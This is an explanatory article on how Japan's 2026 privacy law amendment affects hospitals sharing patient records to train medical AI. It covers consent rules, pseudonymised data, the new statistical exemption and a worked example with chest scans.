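# Patient records and medical AI under Japan's 2026 privacy law amendment

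## How Japanese law treated medical records before the amendment

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the country's general privacy law, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), in 2003. The law now governs how both businesses and public bodies collect, use and share information about people. In July 2026 the Diet amended it to let organisations share personal data, including medical histories, without the patient's consent if the data is used only to produce statistics or general-purpose AI models. The main provisions must take effect by 16 July 2028 and were not in force in early December 2026. Hospitals and AI developers therefore still work under the older rules, which require consent by default, with a few exceptions.

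### Personal information and medical history

The Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) enforces the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI). It writes the detailed rules under the Act, publishes guidelines and a long set of questions and answers, and can issue guidance to a particular business under Article 147. Much of what a hospital may do with its records depends on those questions and answers, because the statute gives few examples.

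The Act defines personal information as information about a living person that identifies them, either by itself or when easily matched with other information. Passport numbers, health insurance numbers, and DNA data detailed enough to identify someone, such as a whole genome sequence, count automatically. Once an organisation keeps personal information in a searchable database, it becomes "personal data" and stricter duties apply, including limits on giving it to others. Electronic patient records and hospital image archives normally qualify as personal data. The definition of personal information excludes records of patients who have died.

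Medical history is sensitive personal information (*yōhairyo kojin jōhō*), a specially protected class that also includes race, creed, social status, criminal record and having been a victim of crime. According to the statute, these facts need special care because handling them carelessly can expose a person to unfair discrimination or prejudice. A cabinet order adds the results of medical examinations and the fact that someone received treatment or medicines, so the class covers nearly everything in a patient's file.

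A hospital needs each patient's consent to give a company records for training a diagnostic program, because Article 27 requires consent for providing any personal data to a third party, sensitive or not. The Act has an opt-out procedure that lets a business pass on data unless the person objects, but it does not cover sensitive personal information. The company needs consent as well, because Article 20 bars a business from acquiring sensitive personal information without it. If the hospital wanted to train the program itself, Article 18 would bar it from using the records beyond the purpose it had specified, unless the patient agreed. Patients can be expected to know that a hospital will use their files for treatment, insurance claims and running its wards, but product development is a less obvious purpose.

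The PPC applied the rule on acquisition to AI training sets three years before the amendment. On 1 June 2023 it issued a warning to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which the law firm Atsumi & Sakai described, in *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023), as the regulator's first step of this kind. According to the PPC's *Alert on the Use of Generative AI Services* (2023), OpenAI was not to acquire sensitive personal information about users or anyone else without consent, unless a statutory exception applied. For material collected for machine learning the PPC asked for four things:

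- OpenAI should take steps to keep sensitive information out of what it collects.
- It should reduce whatever has got in, as soon as possible after collection.
- If some still comes to light, it should delete it or make the person unidentifiable before turning the material into a training dataset.
- If the person concerned or the PPC asks it not to collect such information from a particular site or third party, it should comply unless it has a good reason to refuse.

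The PPC also told OpenAI not to handle any sensitive information that users had typed in after opting out of training, and to announce its purposes in Japanese. The measure was mild. The published summary lists concerns but contains no finding of a breach and no penalty, and in its second and third requests the PPC assumed that some sensitive information would end up in the collected material. The general alert that the PPC published alongside it was more useful to hospitals day to day. A business that enters personal data into a generative AI service without consent may break the law if the data is then used for any purpose other than producing the answer, so the PPC told businesses to check that the service provider would not use it for training. The alert would cover, for example, a doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot.

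### One patient record in four forms

What the APPI requires depends on how closely the data can still be linked to a person. In September 2024 the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare circulated its *Guidelines on the Utilisation of Medical Digital Data for AI Research and Development*, which hospitals and device makers have since used as rules of thumb. A research group led by Ryuji Hamamoto of the National Cancer Center wrote them, mainly with diagnostic AI software in mind. They include a field-by-field list of what to remove from a patient's file. The table below applies that list to an invented patient's record, and adds one plausible anonymised version and one plausible statistic.

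| Form | The invented record | Position under the APPI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Hanako Sato, female, born 14 March 1961; 3-2-1 Honmachi, Minamihara City; telephone number; insurance number; chart no. 0048213; Dr Ken Mori, Minamihara Hospital; blood test 9 June 2025, creatinine 1.42 mg/dL; Fabry disease | Sensitive personal information; the consent rules apply in full |
| Pseudonymised | Record K7Q2; female, born March 1961; Minamihara City; blood test June 2025, creatinine 1.42 mg/dL; Fabry disease | The hospital may choose a new purpose without consent, but may not give the record to a third party |
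| Anonymised | Female, aged 60–69; central Japan; blood test 2025, creatinine 1.4 mg/dL; inherited metabolic disease | The hospital may pass it on without consent; nobody may try to re-identify the patient |
| Statistical | Of 412 women aged 60–69 tested in 2025, 58 had creatinine above 1.0 mg/dL | Not information about an individual; outside the Act |

Pseudonymised information is data that no longer identifies anyone unless it is matched with other information. Under the ministry's list, the hospital must delete the names of the patient and the doctors, the insurance number and any family details, and reduce the address to the municipality. The ministry only recommends removing the chart number, telephone number and hospital's name, and reducing the date of birth to a month, so a record that still contains a telephone number could meet the minimum standard. Sex, test results and diagnosis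 stay unchanged because the category is meant to keep the data about as useful as the original.

The remaining data can sometimes still identify a patient. According to the guidelines, 497 Japanese municipalities had fewer than 10,000 inhabitants in January 2016, and in places that small a home town and a month of birth may be enough to identify one person. Doctors' free-text notes may name relatives or colleagues, so the ministry calls for checking them by a reliable method that includes reading them by eye. Names burnt into a scan need to be blacked out in the pixels themselves, since a layer laid on top can be removed. A face reconstructed in software from a head scan does not normally need to be removed, on the reasoning that people rarely recognise someone from shape alone, without hair or skin colour.

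The legal status of a pseudonymised record depends on who holds it. The hospital normally keeps the original file and could match the two, so for the hospital the record remains personal information. A company that receives only the pseudonymised version usually cannot match it to the original, so for the company it is not personal information. The company still may not try to identify the patient, contact the patient or pass the record to a third party. If the hospital deletes names only as a security measure and intends to keep treating the file as ordinary personal information, the ordinary rules still apply, even if the result looks like pseudonymised information.

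Anonymised information must meet a stricter standard, under which no one can identify the individual or restore the original. Codes that link the record to the hospital's files must be removed, and so must unusual details. Removing the unusual details does the most to reduce the information's value to medicine. The Cabinet Office's *Implementation of the Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Act and Future Measures* (2024) makes the same distinction for the parallel categories in that separate law on medical research data. A pseudonymised record may keep outlying values and the names of rare diseases, but an anonymised one may not. This is why Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, becomes "inherited metabolic disease" in the table.

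Statistical information comes from tallying what many people's records have in common. For example, a company applying for approval of an AI device runs its program on a set of test images, lists whether it read each image correctly, and then totals the results by category. According to the ministry, the APPI does not restrict the company from handing over the totals, provided that no figure corresponds to a particular patient.

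These categories arrived in stages. The 2015 amendment created the PPC, sensitive personal information and anonymised information, and required a review of the law every three years. It took full effect on 30 May 2017, according to a notice to hospitals from the PPC and the health ministry on their *Guidance for the Appropriate Handling of Personal Information by Medical and Care Providers* (2017). The 2020 amendment added pseudonymised information and a duty to report leaks, and gave people stronger rights to have their data deleted. It came into force on 1 April 2022, together with part of the 2021 amendment, according to the two bodies' notice on revising that guidance (2022). The 2021 amendment merged the separate laws for businesses, national bodies and local governments into one, and its remaining part came into force on 1 April 2023, according to a further notice on the guidance (2023).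 These steps added protections, but they also introduced anonymised and pseudonymised information so that organisations could do more with data without asking people first. A timeline by the office of Ryo Koriyama (2026), an opposition member of the upper house who criticised the 2026 bill, presents the steps as a long build-up of protection.

### The routes to a company, and where each one stopped

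Consent was the only basis for sharing records that always worked. The guidelines conclude that it is hard to find another basis that applies generally, rather than case by case, to handing over identifiable records purely for product development. But a training set may draw on many thousands of past patients, and people stop coming to the hospital some time after their treatment ends. *Introduction to the Guidelines on the Utilisation of Medical Digital Data for AI Research and Development* (Hamamoto, 2025) describes the impracticality of asking each of them for consent as the starting point for the guidelines.

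A hospital can also send data to an outside contractor without consent, because the Act does not treat a contractor as a third party. Laboratories routinely receive samples and patient details this way. But the contractor may work only for the hospital's purposes, as the PPC's questions and answers explicitly state, and a company training a program it plans to sell is pursuing its own. The ministry judged outsourcing a difficult basis for product development even if the hospital were treated as the developer and the company as its contractor, because hospitals do not normally lead such development.

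The academic research exemption was broader, and it was often enough for early work. Universities, research institutes and learned societies may acquire, use and share personal data for academic research without consent, unless this risks unfairly harming the rights and interests of the people concerned. The research could also have a commercial aim. A university hospital could share records with a company that joined it in academic research. An ordinary hospital does not count as an academic institution, but it could supply records to a university, and the university's commercial partner could then work on them too.

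The exemption applied only while the work had an academic purpose. The PPC's general guidelines state that handling personal information for product development is not academic research, and its Q&A adds that joint research aimed at commercial use needs consent. The health ministry divided the development of an AI device into seven stages, from first exploration to the period after approval. It expected the academic purpose to diminish over these stages and saw none left by the time a company was writing its application for approval. A company that had received records for exploratory research and lawfully built a prototype with them therefore risked exceeding their permitted purpose if it used the same records to bring the product to market.

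*Law Reform Perspectives on the Act on the Protection of Personal Information in Japan* (Shimpo, 2025), a legal scholar's commentary on the reform plans, objected to how the exemption treated private hospitals and clinics. These routinely take part in medical research, yet they needed consent where a university hospital did not, and during the pandemic this hindered the collection of data that only they had. The objection is fair as it applies to research, but it does not address the company's problem, because product development falls outside the exemption whichever hospital supplies the records.

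The public health exemption applied only if the use was specially necessary to improve public health and consent was difficult to obtain. In the PPC's narrow example of a lawful transfer to a company, a hospital gives case data to a drug maker for research into the mechanism of a disease that lacks good treatments. The results will be widely shared, and the patient has moved away and cannot be reached. The ministry did not rule out that a medical AI program might meet the first condition, but the second was the obstacle because many former patients can still be reached, at some expense.

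It was not entirely clear how difficult getting a patient's consent had to be. Shimpo reports that the authorities traditionally read "difficult" to mean close to impossible, as when a patient is unconscious or missing. In an answer reproduced in the guidelines, the PPC is more lenient and accepts the time and expense of asking as a reason when a hospital uses its own records for an observational study. But the example for transfers to companies mentions only a patient who has moved away, and a cautious legal department would have been unlikely to approve a product that depended on a broader reading.

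Anonymising records avoided the question of consent but made the data less useful. A program meant to recognise rare conditions learns little from records from which the names of those conditions have been removed. Without the linking codes, nobody can join one patient's records from two hospitals or go back to the chart to check a doubtful label. Deloitte Tohmatsu Risk Advisory's *Use of Medical Data and Technology Abroad and the Response Required of Japanese Medical Institutions* (2024) lists both problems among the complaints of data users. A line in a consultancy's slides is weak evidence of how many developers were affected, but the complaint does follow from the legal standard itself. Anonymising also made device approval harder, because it prevents the checks against original patient files that some performance tests require.

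### Joint use of pseudonymised data

After 2022, a company had another lawful way to train a product on hospital records besides asking every patient for consent or using anonymised records. The ministry's guidelines recommend this route, which relies on a provision called joint use. When named organisations use data together for a declared purpose, the Act treats them as a single body, so no transfer to a third party takes place. This helped little with identifiable records, because the patient must have been able to expect the arrangement from the circumstances in which the hospital obtained the data. A patient may well expect a hospital to share a file with a visiting nurse service, but hardly with a software company. This condition does not apply to pseudonymised information.

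The hospital first decides what data the product needs and turns those records into pseudonymised information, which it may do without consent. It then changes the purpose of use to product development and publishes the change. Next it publishes the fact that the data will be used jointly, the items of data covered, the participants, what they will use the data for, and who is responsible for managing it. The hospital and the company sign a contract covering leaks, copying, and the return or destruction of the data, and the hospital hands over the records. The hospital does not have to ask patients or notify them individually, because publishing the information on its website is enough.

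In 2024, the Japan Federation of Medical Devices Associations published *Guidance for Companies on Developing AI Medical Devices Using Pseudonymised Information*. The old law was therefore not a complete ban on training commercial AI without consent.

Joint use ties the company closely to the hospital. The hospital that created the data must stay in the group for as long as anyone uses the data, because the guidelines forbid companies to circulate the records among themselves. AI products stay in use for years, so the hospital needs staff and procedures to support the arrangement for that long. The company may show the dataset to the device regulator, when applying for approval or in consultations beforehand, only if the joint use covers this. If the company later wants data to retrain the product, the ministry advises setting up a new joint use. Genetic data detailed enough to identify a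 person must be removed before joint use begins.

The guidelines include a diagram in which many hospitals share data with many companies. But *Points to Note on the Guidelines* (2024), which the ministry issued that December, explains that the group of users cannot be expanded without limit and must remain one that can reasonably count as a single body. The notice also restricts the guidelines to records that hospitals hold from treating patients, which excludes registries run by learned societies and databases held by companies or the health minister. The research group had left the legal risks of generative AI for later, so developers planning a broad medical language model, rather than a program for reading one kind of scan, found little in the guidelines to rely on.

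## What the amendment allows, step by step

The Diet passed the amendment on 10 July 2026, and the government promulgated it a week later as Act No. 56. The Cabinet had approved the bill and sent it to the Diet in April, the month some web reports wrongly give as the date of enactment. The new rules, mainly Articles 2(13), 30-2 and 31-3, create a statistical exemption, which lifts the consent requirement for data used only to make statistics or qualifying AI models.

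The PPC had proposed the exemption more than a year earlier, in *Approach to the Institutional Issues of the Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2025). It confirmed the plan in *Policy for Amending the Act under the Three-Yearly Review* (2026). The later dates below come from Masayuki Watanabe (2026), a lawyer at Miyake & Partners, whose *Report on the Promulgation of the Amended Act* goes through the amendment article by article.

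| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The PPC begins its three-yearly review of the Act |
| 5 February 2025 | The PPC proposes the exemption |
| 9 January 2026 | The PPC publishes its policy for the bill |
| 7 April 2026 | The Cabinet approves the bill and sends it to the Diet |
| 26 May 2026 | The lower house passes the bill |
| 10 July 2026 | The upper house passes it, which completes enactment |
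| 17 July 2026 | The government promulgates Act No. 56 |
| 17 January 2027 | Some of the penalty provisions take effect |
| By 16 July 2028 | The main provisions, including the exemption, take effect on a date that the Cabinet will set by order |

### What counts as making statistics

The exemption depends on a new legal term, *tōkei sakusei tō*, roughly "making statistics and the like", which Article 2(13) defines. Watanabe, Koshida, Iwata and colleagues (2026) set out the wording in *The Privacy Amendment Bill and Generative AI*. In plain terms, it means extracting information about the elements that make up a large body of information, and classifying, comparing or otherwise analysing it to produce information about the trends or properties of the whole. The result must not be information about an individual. An activity that fits this description qualifies only if PPC rules designate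 it as carrying little risk to people's rights and interests.

The definition gives no minimum size for the "large" body of information. Watanabe gives the shopping habits of 100,000 people as an example that qualifies and one person's creditworthiness as one that does not. For rare diseases, it is unclear whether size would be measured by the number of patients or the number of images. A disease with forty known patients in Japan may still yield many thousands of images.

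The analysis requirement excludes a company that only copies records into a searchable archive. Training a model involves analysis because the software compares many examples and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, to capture what the examples have in common. The government accepted in the Diet that AI development can count as making statistics, but not that every step does, so a developer has to check each stage separately.

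The output must not be about an individual. The PPC usually describes such output as having lost its correspondence with any specific person. A table of average tumour sizes by age group meets this requirement, but a list of patients with a score beside each name does not, even if the company calls the list a statistical analysis. Watanabe adds that a table can also fail if it is divided so finely that readers can identify the one or two people in a cell.

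The low-risk condition concerns what the recipient makes and how, not which records a hospital may hand over. In the definition, the words about low risk describe the act of producing the trend information, and nothing requires the records themselves to be low-risk, anonymised or pseudonymised. The PPC reasoned in its 2025 paper that making and using statistics no longer linked to particular people is unlikely to harm those people. According to Watanabe, the government also told the Diet that it would set no advance limit on the kinds of personal information a recipient could receive, and would not oblige providers to process records first. A hospital can therefore send a company a scan with the patient's name and cancer diagnosis attached, provided that what the company makes from it qualifies, and subject to a separate rule on unnecessary details.

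The PPC's staff have since attached further requirements to the condition. In *Basic Approach to the Cabinet Order and Rules (Draft), Part 2* (2026), dated 1 October, they describe qualifying work as making AI models or statistics that no longer correspond to specific people, with proper systems in place for four things:

- preventing use for other purposes
- preventing unlawful provision to third parties
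- keeping the data secure, which includes preventing anyone from restoring the original data
- deleting data that the work no longer needs

If the final rules follow this draft, a company without such systems would not be "making statistics" in the legal sense, even if its model were harmless, and the hospital could not rely on the exemption to supply the company with patient records.

### Collecting public data and handing over hospital records

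Article 30-2 contains two permissions, which Watanabe warns practitioners not to confuse. The first paragraph lets a developer acquire sensitive personal information without consent if it is already public. The fifth lets someone who holds personal data provide it to a third party without consent, whether or not the data is public.

The permission to acquire mainly matters to companies that collect text and images from the internet. A patient may describe her chemotherapy on an open blog, or a man's friend may mention his epilepsy in a public post. The older rules already let a developer collect the blog without consent, because the patient published the details herself. They also allow this for details published by news organisations and certain other listed bodies, but not for the friend's post. The amendment removes the need for consent whoever published the information, as long as it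 is public when the developer collects it. The permission does not cover the same facts taken from a closed database. In its 2023 warning to OpenAI, the PPC asked the company, among other things, to respect a website's refusal to allow collection. Watanabe and colleagues expect these requests to remain useful guidance, because the new permission covers only data that the developer needs.

The permission that affects hospitals is the permission to provide data, which does not require the data to be public. Under it, a hospital no longer has to restrict data to its original purpose or obtain consent before providing it, and a company no longer has to obtain consent before acquiring sensitive information, as the older law requires. The government confirmed in the Diet that non-public medical histories with names attached could be provided this way. Companies, sole traders, national bodies and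 local governments can all receive the data.

| | Acquiring data, Article 30-2(1) | Providing data, Article 30-2(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A developer collects web pages | A hospital gives patient files to a developer |
| Sensitive data covered | Only data already public | Public and non-public data |
| Who must publish details | The developer | The provider and the recipient |
| Written agreement | Not required | Required |
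| Passing the data on under the exemption | Allowed, if the conditions for providing data are met | Not allowed |

Article 31-3 creates a parallel permission for data that relates to a person but does not identify anyone to the body holding it, such as browsing histories, location data or device numbers. A maker of fitness watches might hold heart-rate logs under device numbers alone. If a recipient can link those logs to named people, it takes on much the same duties as a company that receives hospital records. Public bodies could already provide personal information for making statistics, and the amendment extends that exception to qualifying AI development.

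### An example with 60,000 chest scans

Suppose three hospitals together hold 60,000 chest scans with the radiologists' written reports, and a company wants to use them to train a program that marks possible tumours. The project fits the definition in Article 2(13) because the body of information is large, training compares the images with the findings in the reports, and the resulting model represents what tumours generally look like. The company would still need the systems that the PPC's rules require.

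The company must need the data to make statistics or a qualifying model, and it must handle them only for that purpose. It clearly needs the images and the findings, but not the patients' telephone numbers. According to the PPC's October paper, a hospital may not provide data if they carry a high risk of harm, the work does not need them, and the hospital could delete them without technical difficulty. This is the main limit on what a hospital may provide, and it could require the hospital to remove names.

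Before the transfer, the hospitals and the company must publish their names, a description of what the company will make, and any other items that PPC rules specify. For example, Minamihara Hospital might publish a notice that it is providing chest scans and reports to a named company to train a tumour-detection model. The PPC wants these notices to be transparent and easy to search. Nobody has to write to the patients, so a patient who doesn't look for the notice may never learn that her scan was used.

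Each hospital must also make a paper or electronic agreement with the company stating that the transfer takes place under Article 30-2(5). The PPC considers it desirable for the hospital to also check and record what the company intends to make, which items of data it needs, and what systems it has for protecting them. The October paper presents these checks as good practice, not a legal duty.

After the transfer, the company may use the records only as far as the published work requires. It must keep the notice up to date for as long as it holds the records, or copies of them that still concern living individuals. If it decides to train the program to find rib fractures as well, both the company and the hospitals must normally publish the change before the new work begins. A purely formal change, such as a new company name, can be published promptly afterwards. Watanabe and colleagues think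 that a later version of a model with a different function or market may need a fresh notice or another legal basis.

The company may not pass the records to another developer unless the law specifically permits it. It can hire a contractor to train the model, but it must supervise that contractor, train and oversee its own staff, and keep the data secure. It must also delete the records once it no longer needs them for the work. This could be awkward for a medical device, because the company may want the records for approval tests or to answer later questions from the regulator. It would need to plan for this from the start and make sure it could lawfully keep the records or show them to the regulator.

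If the company were based abroad, it would need a data protection system that meets the PPC's standards. The party sending the data would have to publish information about the arrangement and ensure that the company kept to those standards. According to Watanabe, the government also told the Diet that the exemption does not relax the rules on overseas transfers for training on foreign cloud servers. If a foreign government might access the data, the parties must either inform the people concerned and obtain their consent, or manage the risk through contracts and supervision.

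Patients can still ask the hospital to stop providing their data and the company to stop using or delete it, according to the October paper. Under Article 35, an adult normally needs a legal ground for such a request, such as unlawful handling, so there is no general right to opt out. The amendment makes these requests easier for patients under 16. Their legal representatives can ask for the use or provision of data to stop unless a statutory exception applies, for example where stopping would seriously disrupt the business.

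It is less certain whether the company could combine one patient's records from different hospitals. Records of a patient scanned at two of the three hospitals would be especially useful, because the company could see how a shadow on the lung changed over time. The PPC justified the exemption partly by citing demand for analysing several organisations' data together. But Watanabe lists matching one person's records across several services among the practices that remain hard to justify under the amended law. His concern is most convincing where the matching produces a profile of the person. If the company links two scans only to train a general model and then deletes the link, the definition does not clearly rule this out, but a hospital would be wise to wait for the PPC's guidance.

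The exemption requires less preparation of the records than joint use of pseudonymised data does. The hospitals also do not have to remain members of a group for as long as the company uses the data, although they must help announce changes. However, the company must use the data for a narrower purpose and cannot show the records to others or build individual profiles from them.

### Three variations on the example

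The exemption would not let the company use the scans to estimate each patient's chance of developing lung cancer within five years and send the hospitals a list of names and scores, because each score is information about an individual. The government told the Diet that the definition excludes scoring individuals and using data for personalised advertising or sales. The hospitals could still hire the company as a contractor to analyse their own patients' scans as part of treatment, under the ordinary rules.

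In another version, the company finishes training and then wants to sell the 60,000 records to a second developer that is building its own tumour detector. It cannot, because a company that receives data under the exemption cannot use the exemption again to pass the data on. The sale would also be one of the violations for which the PPC can order a surcharge based on the seller's gain. The second developer's project might qualify for the exemption, but the developer would have to approach the three hospitals itself, make its own agreements with them and publish its own notices.

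In the last version, a company that hospitals pay to store their scans wants to train a model on them for its own product. Under the older law, a contractor may work only for the hospital's purposes, but the Act enforces this mainly through the hospital's duty to supervise the contractor. The new Article 30-3 directly prohibits the contractor from handling the data beyond what the contracted work requires. Watanabe considers training a general-purpose model on a client's data a breach, and thinks a contract clause about "improving the service" is not enough to permit it.

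The hospitals could instead provide the same scans to the storage company under the statistical exemption. For that use, the company would be a third party, both sides would have to publish notices and make the required agreement, and the hospitals' general duty to supervise a contractor would not apply. Watanabe describes this as exchanging one set of burdens for another, and advises organisations to consider first whether an ordinary contract is enough. It usually would be for a hospital that only wanted a statistical report for its own use, but not for a company developing a product to sell to others.

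The amendment contains no provision that treats existing contracts as meeting the new rules for contractors, so a storage agreement signed years earlier will have to comply once the main provisions take effect. Article 58-2 frees contractors from many of the Act's duties if they do no more than follow detailed instructions, for example when scanning paper files. A contractor that decides for itself how to use patient data in training could not rely on this exemption.

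### When the finished model assesses a patient

The tumour-detection model in the example doesn't describe any of the 60,000 patients, but once installed in a hospital, it produces a result about each person scanned. Most clinical AI works this way, whether it reads images, predicts complications or suggests a diagnosis. If the exemption excluded every model that later produces results about individuals, it would be of little use in medicine.

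The wording of Article 2(13) supports a distinction between making a model and using it. The article defines an act of producing information, and in the example that act is complete when the company has trained its model. When a new patient is scanned later, the program applies the general patterns it has learned to that patient's image. The hospital handles the image to treat the patient, as it could before the amendment. Watanabe and colleagues similarly divide their analysis of the bill into a development stage and a use stage. They give AI to support medical care and drug discovery as examples of models developers might train on records provided under the exemption.

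Watanabe's later commentary makes the distinction less clear. He thinks a general model trained on a large dataset may qualify for the exemption. But he advises caution about AI that estimates a person's health risk and shows that person the estimate, and he places AI that scores individual job applicants outside the exemption in principle. These judgments depend on what a system does once in use. If only the training stage mattered, a recruitment model might also qualify, because a developer could train it on thousands of past applications without scoring any of those applicants.

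A more workable test is whose records the model's output comes from. If the company runs its finished model on the 60,000 original scans and returns a list of patients likely to have cancer, it is using the records it received to produce information about individuals, which the exemption forbids. If another hospital runs the model on a new patient, the output comes from that patient's scan and from general patterns the model has learned. On this reading, training a model to predict cancer risk could qualify, as could training one to detect tumours. The PPC could still exclude a recruitment model under the low-risk condition, because it can decide by rule which activities qualify.

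This reading fits the statutory text better than one that bans training any model that will later assess individuals. It also fits the government's acceptance of AI development as a form of making statistics. It is still uncertain, because the PPC could consider a model's intended use when it defines low-risk activities. A company planning a risk-prediction product therefore has more reason to wait for the final rules than one counting pneumonia cases.

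Some products do not clearly separate the two stages. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of data. Watanabe and colleagues think fine-tuning can qualify if it adds general knowledge of a field, such as the vocabulary of radiology reports. Adapting a model to one person's history or preferences would probably not qualify, because the result would concern that person.

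A retrieval system searches a store of documents each time someone asks a question and uses what it finds to write the answer. When a doctor enters a scan, for example, the system might display five similar past patients. The system still contains those patients' records and shows details from them, so it does more than apply general patterns. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that personal information used in retrieval, or typed into a model's prompt, needs a legal basis other than the statistical exemption.

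A company that keeps training its model after release would have to separate that training from the service it provides to hospitals. A hospital may send a scan to an online service for a reading, while the company keeps a copy to improve its model. The reading concerns an individual patient, so the company cannot claim that it handles the scan only to make statistics. A cautious approach would be for the hospital to treat the reading as contracted work and send a separate copy for training under the exemption, with its own notice and agreement. The company would also need technical controls to prevent any other use of the training copies.

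### The rules that the PPC is writing

The Act leaves much of this detail to the PPC. Its rules will determine which kinds of statistical work and AI development carry little risk, what the public notices must contain, how organisations must publish them, and what systems a foreign recipient needs. The PPC plans to explain the rules with examples in guidelines and its questions and answers, including when a recipient "needs" the data. The rules are legally binding, whereas the guidelines explain how the PPC expects organisations to comply. A hospital will need both before it can judge whether a particular transfer is lawful.

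The work began soon after promulgation. The government's e-Gov Data Portal (2026) lists a PPC paper from late August, *Overall Picture of Matters to Be Set by Cabinet Order and Rules (Draft)*, which assigns each outstanding question to a type of legal instrument. The 1 October paper then covered the statistical exemption, contractors' duties and data leak reporting, and left other parts of the amendment, and the guidelines, to later meetings. Both papers are drafts, so the four safeguards and the method of publication could still change.

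Under the draft proposals for public notices, each exempt transfer would have to appear on a single web page that search engines can read and that names both parties (Rijo, 2026, *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data without consent*). This would help a patient or journalist find out where a hospital's data had gone, but it would be less useful to patients who did not know such pages existed. The supplementary resolutions that Diet committees attached to the bill also ask the PPC to monitor these notices and publish information about them.

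It is also unclear how much a notice must reveal about the project. Watanabe and colleagues contrast a notice that mentions only the initial training of a language model with one that gives the amount of text, the kinds of sources and the intended abilities. Developers may regard some of those details as business secrets. Patients would learn very little from a medical records notice that mentioned only "AI development", but many could work out whether their own files were included if it named the department, the years covered and the type of scan.

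The PPC is also revising its general advice on data security. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that the PPC had agreed draft changes on 28 October and invited comments from 29 October to 27 November. The draft adds examples of security measures, such as requiring more than a password to log in and limiting the number of accounts with special privileges. Companies that receive hospital records will have the same basic duty of security as other businesses, so these examples are likely to influence what the PPC expects of them, even though the draft was not written specifically for the statistical exemption.

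The government told the Diet that it would consult interested parties, including start-ups, and provide practical examples and checklists. Hospitals will also need guidance written for medicine. A supplementary resolution in the upper house calls for revised medical guidelines that explain how the exemption fits with doctors' duty of confidentiality and the ethical rules for research.

### Changes for research hospitals and public health

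The amendment also changes two older exceptions that matter to hospitals. Neither is limited to producing statistics, so each can cover work on individual cases that the statistical exemption does not allow.

The amendment counts hospitals and other bodies whose purpose is to provide medical care as academic research institutions under the academic research exception. This change, which the PPC announced in its January 2026 policy, addresses Shimpo's objection about private hospitals. For example, a community hospital that wants to compare two pneumonia treatments should find it easier to join a study as a research institution in its own right.

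According to Watanabe, the amendment reorganises the exception for acquiring and providing sensitive information mainly around joint academic research. A company may benefit if it is a genuine partner in such a study, but it cannot rely on the exception by calling a project research when its real aim is to develop a product or find customers. A company building a commercial tumour detector would therefore still rely on the statistical exemption or joint use.

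Until now, an organisation relying on the public health exception has had to show that consent was difficult to obtain. The amendment lets it show instead that it has reasonable grounds for not obtaining consent. The same alternative applies to the exception for protecting someone's life, body or property. This alternative covers using data for a new purpose, acquiring sensitive information and providing data to a third party.

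This could matter where a hospital can contact its patients but has a good reason not to ask them. During an outbreak, for example, waiting for thousands of replies could delay urgent work, and differences between the people who refused and those who agreed might distort the results. Watanabe suggests weighing the public benefit, the urgency, the alternatives, the disadvantage to the individual and whether the decision could be explained afterwards. An organisation should also record its reasons.

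The exception still requires a special need to improve public health. A company could not meet this requirement merely by arguing that its product might help patients one day, or that asking for consent would be expensive. But the new wording makes the exception easier to use for a project with a clear public benefit, because a patient no longer has to be practically impossible to reach. How much easier will depend on what the PPC accepts as reasonable grounds.

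The amendment creates one more exception. It applies when the circumstances in which an organisation obtained the data make it clear that the proposed use is not against the person's wishes and would not harm their rights or interests. The standard example is a booking website that passes a guest's details to a hotel. PPC rules will define the cases covered. An AI developer is unlikely to gain much from this exception, because patients who give a hospital information for treatment do not ordinarily expect it to reach a software company, and a sentence buried in the hospital's terms would not make them expect it.

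## The case for: what supporters expect for medical AI in Japan

A company starting a new study can ask each patient for consent at the first appointment, but training medical AI usually requires the records of past patients. The government, the drug industry and Japan's main business federation want to use these records without asking each patient. They argue that asking is impractical and that a model containing only general patterns does patients little harm.

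### Asking patients who have already left

Katsuya Uga, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo and a leading scholar of information law, considers the exemption the amendment's main deregulatory measure. In BUSINESS LAWYERS's *Professor Katsuya Uga on the 2026 Amendment of the Privacy Law* (2026), an interview for company lawyers, he says that developers who collect web pages can hardly avoid collecting sensitive information. He considers it unrealistic to ask everyone concerned for consent, so the most conscientious companies hold back. Developers who need another organisation's data can also rarely get consent from every person in it. Uga has reservations about the rest of the package, and regrets that the surcharge is narrow and that the government dropped the proposal to allow lawsuits by consumer groups.

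The existing public health exception seldom helps a company with this problem, because it applies only when consent is "difficult" to obtain. Kawajiri (2026), in *How to Prepare for the Next Emergency*, a set of slides for the Tokyo Foundation, cites another PPC example, in which finding contact details would be enormously expensive and there is no time to do it. A company training a tumour-detection program could hardly claim that kind of urgency. Kawajiri calls the amendment a first step towards clearer legal conditions, after a pandemic in which Japan relied on ministry notices.

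At a government meeting in January 2026, a representative of the Japan Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association said that the health ministry and the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development, a public funding body, hold data from patients who agreed to further use (Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council, *16th Study Group on Data Utilisation Systems*, 2026). In many cases it is unclear whether that agreement covers use by industry, so the holders hesitate to release the data. The association has high hopes that the exemption will make the data available, in combination with a planned scheme under which the state certifies business plans that use government data.

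This is one of the most specific benefits supporters have named, and it seems realistic, since the data exist and the obstacle is legal doubt. It would be harder to defend releasing data from patients whose forms expressly promised that no company would see them, because the exemption lifts the APPI's consent requirement but does not release researchers from promises they made.

Old records can also prove useful for purposes no one foresaw. Kengo Miyo, who runs medical information systems at the Japan Institute for Health Security, gave an example at a March 2026 hearing, recorded in the Council for Promotion of Regulatory Reform's *Minutes of the 10th Working Group on Health, Medical and Nursing Care* (2026). His institute had found records of Spanish flu patients, whose doctors in 1918 could not have asked for consent to a comparison with COVID-19. An analysis put the patients' death rate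 in hospital at 8%, close to the 7.3% of the early COVID-19 period.

### Who is missing when patients must be asked

Requiring consent can make a dataset less accurate as well as smaller. Keidanren, the business federation, told the March hearing that even an opt-out, in which hospitals notify patients and leave out those who object, could bias the data and leave gaps. Keidanren gave no measurements, and the size of the effect would depend on the disease and on how hospitals asked. If older or sicker patients replied to consent requests less often, a program would be trained on less data about the people most likely to need it.

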